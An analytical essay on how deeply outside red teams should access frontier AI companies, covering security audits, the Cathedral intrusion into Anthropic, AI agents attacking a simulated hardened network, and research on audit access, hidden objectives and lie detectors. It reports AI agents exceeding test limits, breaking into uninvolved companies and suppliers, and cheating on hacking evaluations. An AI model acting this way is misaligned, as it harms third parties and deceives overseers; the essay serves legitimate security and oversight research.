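CyberInsider reports that the high-risk flaws could have exposed users' messages, and that Meta addressed all 28 issues before releasing the feature. Meta may not have repaired every one, since a company can reasonably respond to an informational finding by explaining why it accepts the risk. But Trail of Bits also reviewed the fixes, so readers don't have to rely only on Meta's account.

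Trail of Bits dated the full report August 2025, but CyberInsider reports that it was published in April 2026. Such a delay gives a company time to finish repairs, but it also means that users may rely on a service before they can read about its early flaws.

### The second WhatsApp review

Meta hired the other firm, NCC Group, in late January 2025, according to the firm's *Public Report* (2025). The firm's specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days on the work, CyberInsider reports. They approved of the system's privacy protections overall but warned that the system depended heavily on certain components and that attackers could still exploit some weaknesses.

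NCC Group (2025) says in its full report that the consultants worked mainly by reading source code. They also ran some tests on working copies of the service in Meta's development environments. Meta's employees answered questions in a dedicated chat group, and NCC Group later retested the fixes to its findings. The consultants used copies of the code made at the start of the review, so they could have missed flaws that Meta's programmers introduced later.

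heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings by NCC Group and adds them to Trail of Bits' 28 to get 49. This doesn't necessarily mean 49 different flaws, because both firms may have reported some of the same ones. Nor does it mean that Trail of Bits did better work. It lists its effort as 12 weeks, or about 60 person-days if these are one person's working weeks, so it reported more issues in roughly half the time. But 12 of its issues were informational, and the firms may have divided up problems differently.

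Together, the two firms spent about 175 person-days on one service, while RAND's SL3 attacker has about 600 person-days for a whole company. NCC Group describes its work as a "best effort, time-boxed review" and warns that no such review could be exhaustive, even with more time.

These engagements gave outsiders the design, the code and help from staff, which RAND's team would also get at the start. But they weren't full red-team exercises. NCC Group spent most of its time reading and ran its live tests in development environments, where a mistake can't harm users. That method can reveal a faulty check in the code but not whether Meta's security staff would notice an intruder in the live service.

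### Google's and Apple's private AI services

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for mobile devices. It sends demanding AI tasks to Google's servers and aims to keep the user's data as private as it would be on the device (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). Google hired NCC Group in spring 2025.

NCC Group's full report on this work (2025) is unusually detailed about the effort involved. Ten consultants worked remotely for a total of 100 person-days.

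| Part of the Google review | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 |
| Selected parts, including the relay that hides users' addresses and the server that receives requests | 44 |
| Writing and checking the public report | 15 |

The technical work therefore took 85 person-days, and the public report took almost a sixth of the total. A client that wants to publish its results has to pay for this extra work, which may be one reason companies don't publish them more often. The breakdown also shows that the work was selective. For example, NCC Group reviewed the source code of the server that receives requests, but only the configuration of the system that controls outgoing connections.

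One finding concerned the relay that hides users' addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that differences in timing could have allowed someone to "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once, making it harder to match a request to a person. This argument is plausible for a busy service but weaker when few people are using it. Readers need the finding as well as Google's rating so that they can judge whether the rating is justified.

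Apple opened its equivalent, Private Cloud Compute, to all researchers. In October 2024 it published a detailed security guide, the source code of some components, and tools that let researchers run the server software on their own Macs. It also offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Anyone with the skill can do some whitebox work on the system without a contract. But researchers choose which parts to study and for how long, so Apple's program has no total of person-days to compare with NCC Group's. If nobody reports a serious flaw, Apple can't easily tell whether the system is strong or the best researchers were working on other things.

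All three services had an advantage over a frontier AI company's main network, because their designers built them so that outsiders could verify a limited promise about users' data. A company's main network has grown around its researchers' daily work, and no single promise covers everything an attacker might do there.

### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) that SpecterOps, a US security firm, would test its defences through "realistic simulated attacks across our infrastructure". OpenAI described this work as continuous, which would go further than an annual penetration test.

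The announcement omits almost all the details needed to compare the work with RAND's conditions. OpenAI didn't disclose the team's size, its budget, or whether it would receive source code, design documents or employees' logins. OpenAI also reported no findings. SpecterOps specialises in imitating attackers, so it may well be skilled enough, but its tests could be anything from a modest blackbox exercise to the full engagement that RAND describes.

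OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The new maximum is a tenth of the budget RAND assumes an SL3 attacker has for one operation. It may attract skilled people, but they get no inside help and are paid only if they succeed, so few could afford to spend months on a difficult attack.

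In November 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's models in security tests for other clients. This gives the firm a commercial interest in good relations with OpenAI, whose defences it was hired to attack.

A METR employee with substantial inside access spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched (METR, 2026). In a similar exercise at OpenAI, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise tested how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour, so it provides little evidence about how well the company would defend against a human thief.

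### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. This is the most widely reported outside test of an AI company's network, but it was not a whitebox engagement.

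*The Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the newspaper's story in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Both companies agree that this happened, but they disagree about how much it matters.

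| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers reach? | Meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced AI models | Limited parts of the sales, HR and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records |
| What does it mean? | Ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
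| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It kept its access to data to an absolute minimum | It broke some of the programme's rules and didn't accurately disclose everything it had done |

Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials, disabled the commercial software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

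According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' products. If so, the 12-hour figure understates the effort because it covers only the successful route. Even with those days included, the operation would be much shorter than the several months that RAND allows an SL3 attacker.

The intrusion is good evidence of a weakness in how Anthropic managed its outside software. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's request. He considered the problem significant and said Anthropic could have done better, but added that many companies struggle to control the outside applications they connect to their systems.

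The intrusion is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights. Cathedral didn't reach them, but the published accounts don't show how hard it tried, or whether it could have moved from the business systems to the servers that hold them. A whitebox team given an employee's login and the network plans could have answered the second question. The Slack messages may matter more than they seem to if they contained valuable research insights, but neither side has said whether they did.

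### AI agents and the cost of an attack

RAND asked for substantial funding because skilled people are expensive and take a long time to carry out complicated attacks. AI agents are beginning to change both the expense and the time. The clearest measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, which switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's models and tested them on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network.

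Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate zones for ordinary business, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone without human help.

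| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline are well below the median time. The 12 successes are strong evidence that the result wasn't luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

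Progress has been fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. Eight months later, two models could break into a much better defended one.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. There were no security staff or AI system to notice the intrusion and shut the models out. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates.

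Other conditions may have made the test harder. The simulated network had no real employees for the models to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often exploit. The institute also notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. It is therefore hard to say how the models would do against a real company, particularly since most companies now rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy doesn't include.

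Even so, RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with several days and $1,000, could afford five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and complete them one after another in a little over three days. The amateur would first need a version of the model without safeguards, obtained through a jailbreak or stolen weights. But RAND sorts attackers partly by how many experts they can employ, which is less useful when software can do some of the experts' work. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to reassess their risks.

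Defenders can benefit from the same prices. A company that ran a similar test every night for a year would spend about $61,000 on the model, far less than the cost of employing ten specialists for the same period. It could test the network after each change and quickly check whether a repair had closed the route that an earlier run had found. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described a similar effort, in which its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform.

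But the $168 covers only the model's work. A company would still need to pay people to prepare the test, supervise the agents, confirm their findings and make the repairs. It would also need people for some of the attacks that RAND worries about, such as entering a building or winning an employee's trust. Agents make the technical part of an elite team's work cheaper, so the company could spend more of its budget on these attacks.

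Agents may also be worse at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate in simulated network attacks was 100 percent, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52 percent, almost the same as the older model's 51 percent. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it mostly tested breaking in, the skill at which these models are strongest. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the institute's result, but the two organisations used different tests, and a "hardened" network that nobody is watching may be easier to attack than the targets Irregular had in mind.

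### Keeping agents within the rules

A human red team signs a contract that lists what it may attack. AI agents can receive the same instructions, but they don't always follow them. In a test by the AI Security Institute, models exceeded the test's limits. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models broke into three outside companies (Fortune, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026).

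This problem persists in more capable models. In September the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A red team using such an agent might find the kind of supplier weakness that Cathedral found, but the agent could also break into a supplier that never agreed to the test.

The institute also found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. If an agent reports that it has reached the weights, someone needs to check that it used a route open to a real attacker and didn't exploit a mistake in the test. Reports of failure need checking too, because the agent may have given up early or misunderstood the task.

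An agent with whitebox access, including the source code and an employee's login, can do more damage if it strays outside the test. A company can reduce this risk by blocking the agent's connections to outside systems and having a person approve any step that could affect live services, but these controls slow the test and may stop the agent from trying some attack routes.

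## Does inside access find more than testing from outside?

A fair test of whitebox red-teaming would have two equally skilled teams attack the same company's safeguards for the same number of days, with only one team given the design and code. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a frontier AI company. The government engagements of 2025 don't provide this comparison, because no second team attacked the same safeguards without inside help.

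The nearest evidence comes from two other fields, and none of it tests the security of a company. Software researchers have compared reading a program's code with attacking the program from outside. Their studies vary the kind of access that RAND has in mind, but they test websites and medical records systems. Machine-learning researchers have measured how well auditors do with more or less access to an AI model's internals, such as its weights and activations, but they haven't varied access to a company's design and code.

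### Nine versions of one website

The clearest counts come from Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011). In a programming contest, nine professional teams had each spent 30 hours building the same website for meeting people. Finifter and Wagner searched all nine for security flaws in two ways. Finifter read the source code and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. They also ran Burp Suite Professional, an automated tool that attacks a running website without seeing its code, and checked its findings by hand.

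| Flaws found by | All nine sites | Without the worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Code review only | 52 | 40 |
| Outside tool only | 20 | 17 |
| Both | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 91 | 58 |

A company that used only the outside tool would have missed 52 of the 91 flaws, and one that only read the code would have missed 20. Both methods found 19 of the flaws, but 18 of those were in a single badly built site and only one was in the other eight sites. Results also varied widely between sites. On one Java site the tool found seven flaws and the reviewer found one, while on another the reviewer found five and the tool found none.

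The two methods were good at different things. Seven of the nine sites stored passwords insecurely, and the tool reported none of them, because a visitor can't see how a site stores its passwords. The reviewer also found more ways to get around the login. The tool was better at finding two kinds of flaw in which a site mishandles what a visitor types.

Finifter and Wagner looked into why the reviewer had missed 20 flaws. In eight cases the reviewer had spotted a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so the problem was probably inattention rather than lack of skill. Another eight were in third-party code that the teams had used and the reviewer hadn't read. The reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to find the last four.

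A whitebox red team reads the code and attacks the running system, so it could in principle have found all 91 vulnerabilities. This is a better argument for whitebox work than the fact that the reviewer found more than the tool. Finifter and Wagner suggest that any organisation able to afford a code review should add an outside test, which costs little by comparison.

### A program with four million lines

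Each website was small enough for one person to read in a few hours. Elder, Zahan and colleagues studied OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code, in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022). They repeated, on a much larger program, a comparison that Austin and Williams made in 2011 on two other medical records systems.

Elder and colleagues compared four methods. In one, automated scanners search the source code for patterns that suggest a flaw. The other three work from outside, without the source code. In these, people carry out a written list of tests, people explore the program and attack whatever looks weak, or automated tools attack it.

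| Method | Uses the code | Flaws | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanners | Yes | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| People exploring | No | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| People following a test list | No | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | No | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

The scanners found by far the most flaws, but most of them were minor. The people exploring the program found slightly more of the severe ones. Their total of 185 comes from a large graduate class, so the hourly rate is a fairer comparison, and their rate was also higher.

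The methods again found different flaws. The other methods found only one of the 823 flaws that the scanners found. A hospital that relied on the scanners alone would have missed 187 of the 329 more severe flaws, and one that relied on all three outside methods would have missed at least 141.

Austin and Williams had also found that code scanners reported the most flaws and that each method found some that the others missed. For a 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, researchers checked by hand whether more than one method could find the same flaw. The small overlap between methods is therefore fairly well established for this kind of software, but their ranking by speed is not. In the earlier work, automated tools found more flaws per hour than people did, whereas on OpenMRS the people exploring the program were fastest.

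False alarms are another drawback of scanning code automatically, though they seem to have fallen sharply. On the three systems in the earlier work, the scanner raised 9,140 alerts, and about five in six were false. On OpenMRS, two newer scanners raised 962 alerts, and 20 were false. The programs differed too, so better scanners may not explain the whole improvement. Outside tools can also waste a tester's time with false alarms. One of the two that Elder and colleagues used raised 2,862 alerts, and 91 percent were false.

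### Access or skill?

Finifter and Wagner compared a person who had the code with an automated tool that didn't, so their result mixes the effect of access with the effect of human judgement. The OpenMRS figures compare automated tools with each other. Code scanners found eight times as many severe flaws as attack tools did, and found flaws about twice as fast. In an experiment by Scandariato and colleagues, summarised by Elder and colleagues, nine participants also worked more efficiently with code scanners than with outside attack tools.

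These comparisons suggest that access to code helps when the testers are otherwise similar. But graduate students without the code found flaws faster than scanners that had it, so skill can matter more than access. RAND calls for both skill and access, but neither study of medical software tried that combination. Elder and colleagues thought it infeasible for people to read all of OpenMRS.

Finifter read about 21,000 lines in 26 hours, or about 800 lines an hour. By a rough calculation, one person reading at that speed would need more than 600 working days to read OpenMRS, which is about as much effort as RAND's SL3 attacker puts into an entire operation. A frontier AI company's software may well be larger. A whitebox team therefore has to choose what to read, and design documents help by showing which parts of the code handle the weights. AI agents may reduce the effort of reading the rest,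 but none of these studies tested them.

All of this evidence concerns flaws in a single application. It doesn't cover stolen logins, bribed employees or badly separated networks, which account for many of the routes RAND worries about. A software flaw's importance can also depend on context. The makers of OpenMRS gave low priority to error messages that reveal details of the source code, because anyone can download that code. The same messages could help an intruder at a company that keeps its code secret.

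### The argument against blackbox audits of AI models

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that outside testing of AI models is insufficient. An auditor who can only send queries can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so the auditor can easily miss rare failures and planted backdoors. If the company knows which questions the auditor will ask, it can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

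A blackbox audit can prove that a model has a fault but can't prove that it has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An outside auditor can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users and report that they look the same. An auditor with inside access can also check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will treat both groups alike on untested questions.

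Inside access also makes attacks more efficient. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, while an outsider has to find them by trial and error. Outsiders can sometimes get this advantage by using another model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model, whose internals anyone can study, and then tried them on the closed ones.

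They concede that some blackbox methods are competitive, particularly against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. But they claim that the two kinds of access produce different attacks, so an auditor who uses only one will miss some failures. This is much the same pattern as in the software studies.

Casper and colleagues' argument is closest to RAND's when it discusses the developer's code and documents. An auditor who wants to retrain a model as part of a test may need settings that took the developer weeks or months to work out, and can save that time by reusing the developer's code. Reports of internal tests show where the developer has already looked. These benefits are plausible, but Casper and colleagues support them with examples rather than measurements.

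Google said in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more reasonable for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, than for the filters, login systems and servers around it, which are largely conventional software.

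### Three audit tasks

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) reports an experiment comparing the value of access with that of more queries or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it could use, and how large it was. They used probe size as the measure of computing power.

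| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's response to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
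| Most access | Raw score and three hidden layers | Raw score and three hidden layers | Word probabilities and activations at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mostly to one hidden layer |

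A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and output. Goyal and colleagues revealed the layers in order, starting with the one nearest the output.

Full access hardly helped on the fairness task. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

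Access mattered most in the manipulation task. Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who receives one query but secretly returns the model's response to another, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the query that later layers lose. With full access, the average was about 0.69, so a typical probe still made many mistakes.

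On the lie task, access brought strongly diminishing returns. Giving the probes access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data only partly made up for missing access. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98.

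The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Scores based only on the reply text ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 on Mistral's model and by 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral's was also the only model on which deeper layers kept improving the score. A regulator who based an access rule on one of these models might therefore require too little access for another, or more than an auditor could use.

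A more serious weakness of the lie detectors was that they worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on lies that arose in other ways, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer to a question under pressure, access to the hidden layers made detection slightly worse. The probes had probably learned details of the instructed lies that didn't apply to the others. An auditor with deep access could become very confident in a detector that fails on the lies the auditor needs to catch.

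The experiment is good evidence that the value of access depends on what an auditor wants to find out. It is weaker evidence about how much access a real audit needs, since the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. It is also useful in negotiations over access, because if one hidden layer gives most of the benefit, a company can offer that layer and keep the rest of the model private.

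### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

This is the most direct case of outside testers missing something that insiders found. But it is a single game, and the unsuccessful team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Goyal and colleagues also cite a separate comparison in which deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

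### Altering the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) let testers change a model as well as look inside it. They trained 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to forget hazardous knowledge of biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the text the model received, and six altered the model itself.

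The original model answered 70 percent of a set of biology questions correctly. The method with the best overall score for removing this knowledge cut the figure to 26 percent, and the most effective outside attack raised it only to 28 percent. An outside tester could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the most effective way of altering the model raised the figure to 66 percent, so the training had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

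For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five outside attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another outside attack, which it kept secret from most of the researchers. Further training did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

Che and colleagues argue that testers can alter a model to estimate cautiously what outside attackers might achieve, including with attacks not yet invented. They also tried to predict each model version's worst result under outside attack. Predictions based only on other outside attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results, and adding results from altered models raised it modestly, to 0.83.

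How to use such a test depends on the threat. Someone who steals the weights can alter the model at will, so the 66 percent figure is the relevant one for theft. A customer of a closed service usually can't alter the model so freely, so the same figure may greatly overstate the danger from customers. Che and colleagues also studied only one small family of models. When they repeated the work on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, further training again tended to beat outside attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of one method reliably predict the results of the other.

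### What outside testing does better

One argument for blackbox testing is that it is realistic. If a tester with an ordinary account gets past the safeguards, a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same, and the company can't attribute the result to special access. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the results of blackbox audits reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. They consider blackbox access the minimum for an informative audit, because without it an auditor has no concrete evidence about the particular system, but they leave open when an auditor needs more access.

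Some faults appear only in the running product, which includes settings, updates and other companies' software. Eight of the flaws that Finifter missed were in other developers' code. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through products from Anthropic's suppliers, which a review of Anthropic's own code would not have covered. A whitebox team can also look for such faults, but only if it leaves enough time to attack the real system.

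Testing from outside is also more independent. A team that relies on the company for documents sees what the company chooses to show it, and may adopt the company's view of where the risks are. An outsider can start without that view and doesn't need the company to prepare anything. But some of this independence is lost if the company knows who is asking, because it could then substitute responses. The manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that an auditor who sees only final answers may be unable to detect this. Testing through an ordinary customer's account, which the company can't tell apart from any other, would reduce the risk.

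Blackbox tests are also easy to repeat at scale. Cen and Alur point out that these tests don't depend on a system's inner workings, so a tester can put the same questions to every company's model, compare the answers, and repeat the tests after each update. But Charnock and colleagues warn that caps on the number of queries members of the public can make may leave a tester with too few results to be statistically convincing.

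Many more people can take part in outside tests, which can make up for their lack of inside knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 outsiders work independently and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. Together they would find it about 87 percent of the time, while a whitebox team of ten, each with a 10 percent chance, would find it about 65 percent of the time. But some flaws appear only under a condition that outsiders almost never encounter. If each outsider's chance is only 0.01 percent, all 200 together would find the flaw about 2 percent of the time. In that case, a company would do much better to let somebody read the code.

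Automation also helps outside testers. The AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 showed that strong safeguards can be defeated without inside access, although such access may still help the company understand why a defence broke.

### Strengths, gaps and costs

The methods find different things, but they draw on the same limited money and time. Deeper access takes up more of the company's time, but Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms in tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators would have more context for their results. Avoiding work on false alarms may therefore make up for some of the extra time.

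The whitebox row of this table depends partly on inference from ordinary software and on RAND's reasoning.

| Approach | Finds well | Tends to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox testing | Routes open to any customer or stranger; wrong settings; faults in suppliers' software | Flaws behind rare conditions; weak inner defences behind a strong outer one; knowledge that training has hidden in a model | Testers' time spent learning the system; little work for the company |
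| Greybox testing | Weaknesses in particular safeguards, especially when testers can see scores or switch layers off | Anything outside the part that the company chose to reveal | Staff time for prototypes, accounts and explanations; some risk of leaks |
| Whitebox red-teaming | Faults in the design; rarely used functions; damage that an insider could do; failures of inner layers | Differences between the documents and the real system, if the team spends too long reading; code that the company doesn't hold | Elite staff for months; supervision; serious harm if the design or findings leak |
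| Model-internals access | Hidden knowledge; signs of manipulated answers; lies similar to those the detector has learned | New kinds of lie; every weakness in networks, buildings and staff | Specialist skills and computing power; risk to the weights unless they stay on the company's servers |

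## Who pays the team, and who controls what it may publish?

A red team's report can embarrass the company that ordered it. That company usually chooses the team and decides what it may see, and often pays for the work. It can influence the result without editing the report, for example by hiring a team it expects to be lenient or by giving a tough team a narrow task. A team that hopes for another contract also has reason to soften its criticism.

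Refusing a company's money removes only part of a team's conflict of interest, because the team still depends on the company for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that wanting to stay on good terms with these companies influenced its process and which unflattering claims it made.

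### Where the money can come from

The companies themselves can supply the largest sums. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

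Accenture has a lot to lose from a harsh finding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

Governments fund AISI and CAISI. Their teams don't depend on AI companies for income, but they still need a company's permission to test its models wherever testing is voluntary. Government money also goes to private evaluators. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

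Most of METR's income is philanthropic. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. At the budgets RAND assumes for attackers, that would fund 71 operations at SL3 or seven at SL4, but none at SL5. METR has other plans for the money, but the comparison suggests that donors could fund serious tests that imitate criminal attackers, though not a full imitation of the strongest states.

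METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free tokens from the companies, which let it use their models without paying. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens are worth cash because they are the main thing the companies sell. This objection is stronger for the research and engineering that METR also does with free tokens than for its tests of the models, which can't be done without running them.

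Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Coefficient Giving is a grant-maker whose main funders, according to Gyges, have invested in Anthropic. The connection is indirect and doesn't prove that anyone influenced METR, but it illustrates how donors can have a stake in the company under test.

Under a pooled fee, every AI company would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the testers. No single company could then cut off a team's income because it disliked a report. But the companies would still share an interest in cheap, lenient tests, so the fund would need managers they didn't appoint. The fund also couldn't help a team if a company refused to let the team test its models.

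### Should a successful attack earn a bonus?

RAND wants the red team to have substantial funding, and Nevo would tie part of its pay to success. On 18 September 2026, the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter that seems to forbid such a bonus. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should turn down any money or other benefit that depends on what they find, and Nevo's bonus would depend on finding a route to the weights.

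The letter is about embedded evaluators, however, whose conclusions are often matters of judgement. If an evaluator concludes that a company manages its risks well, outsiders can't easily check this, and a bonus for either answer would make the conclusion hard to believe. A red team can prove it succeeded by producing the file it had to retrieve. Bug bounties already pay for findings, and they work because the researcher has to demonstrate the flaw.

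Nevo's bonus also rewards the team for giving the client bad news, so the team has no reason to flatter the client, but it may encourage them to exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

RAND's demand is easier to reconcile with the letter, because a large fixed fee doesn't depend on what the team finds. But if the team hopes for another contract, its expected income can still depend on its findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm earns $1 million for a test and a $200,000 bonus if it reaches the weights. It has a 90 percent chance of winning next year's $1 million contract if it writes a mild report, but only 60 percent if it writes a damning one. The damning report costs it $300,000 in expected income, more than the bonus. The letter tries to address this by calling for funding that continues after unflattering findings and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

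A company could satisfy most of both demands by paying the whole sum, including the bonus, to an independent body before the test. That body would pay the attackers their bonus after confirming that they had reached the target. Other people, on fixed pay, would write the public assessment. If the attack failed, the bonus money would fund further testing, so the company wouldn't profit from the team's failure. This would still break the letter's rule as written, but it would avoid the main danger, that an assessor earns more by reaching a particular conclusion. No AI company appears to have tried it.

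### The Hugging Face inquiry

Evaluators who take no money can still face tight restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, according to their statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They therefore spent at most 18 person-days on site, compared with the 100 person-days NCC Group spent on Google's Private AI Compute.

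Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the breach and list its limits. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public.

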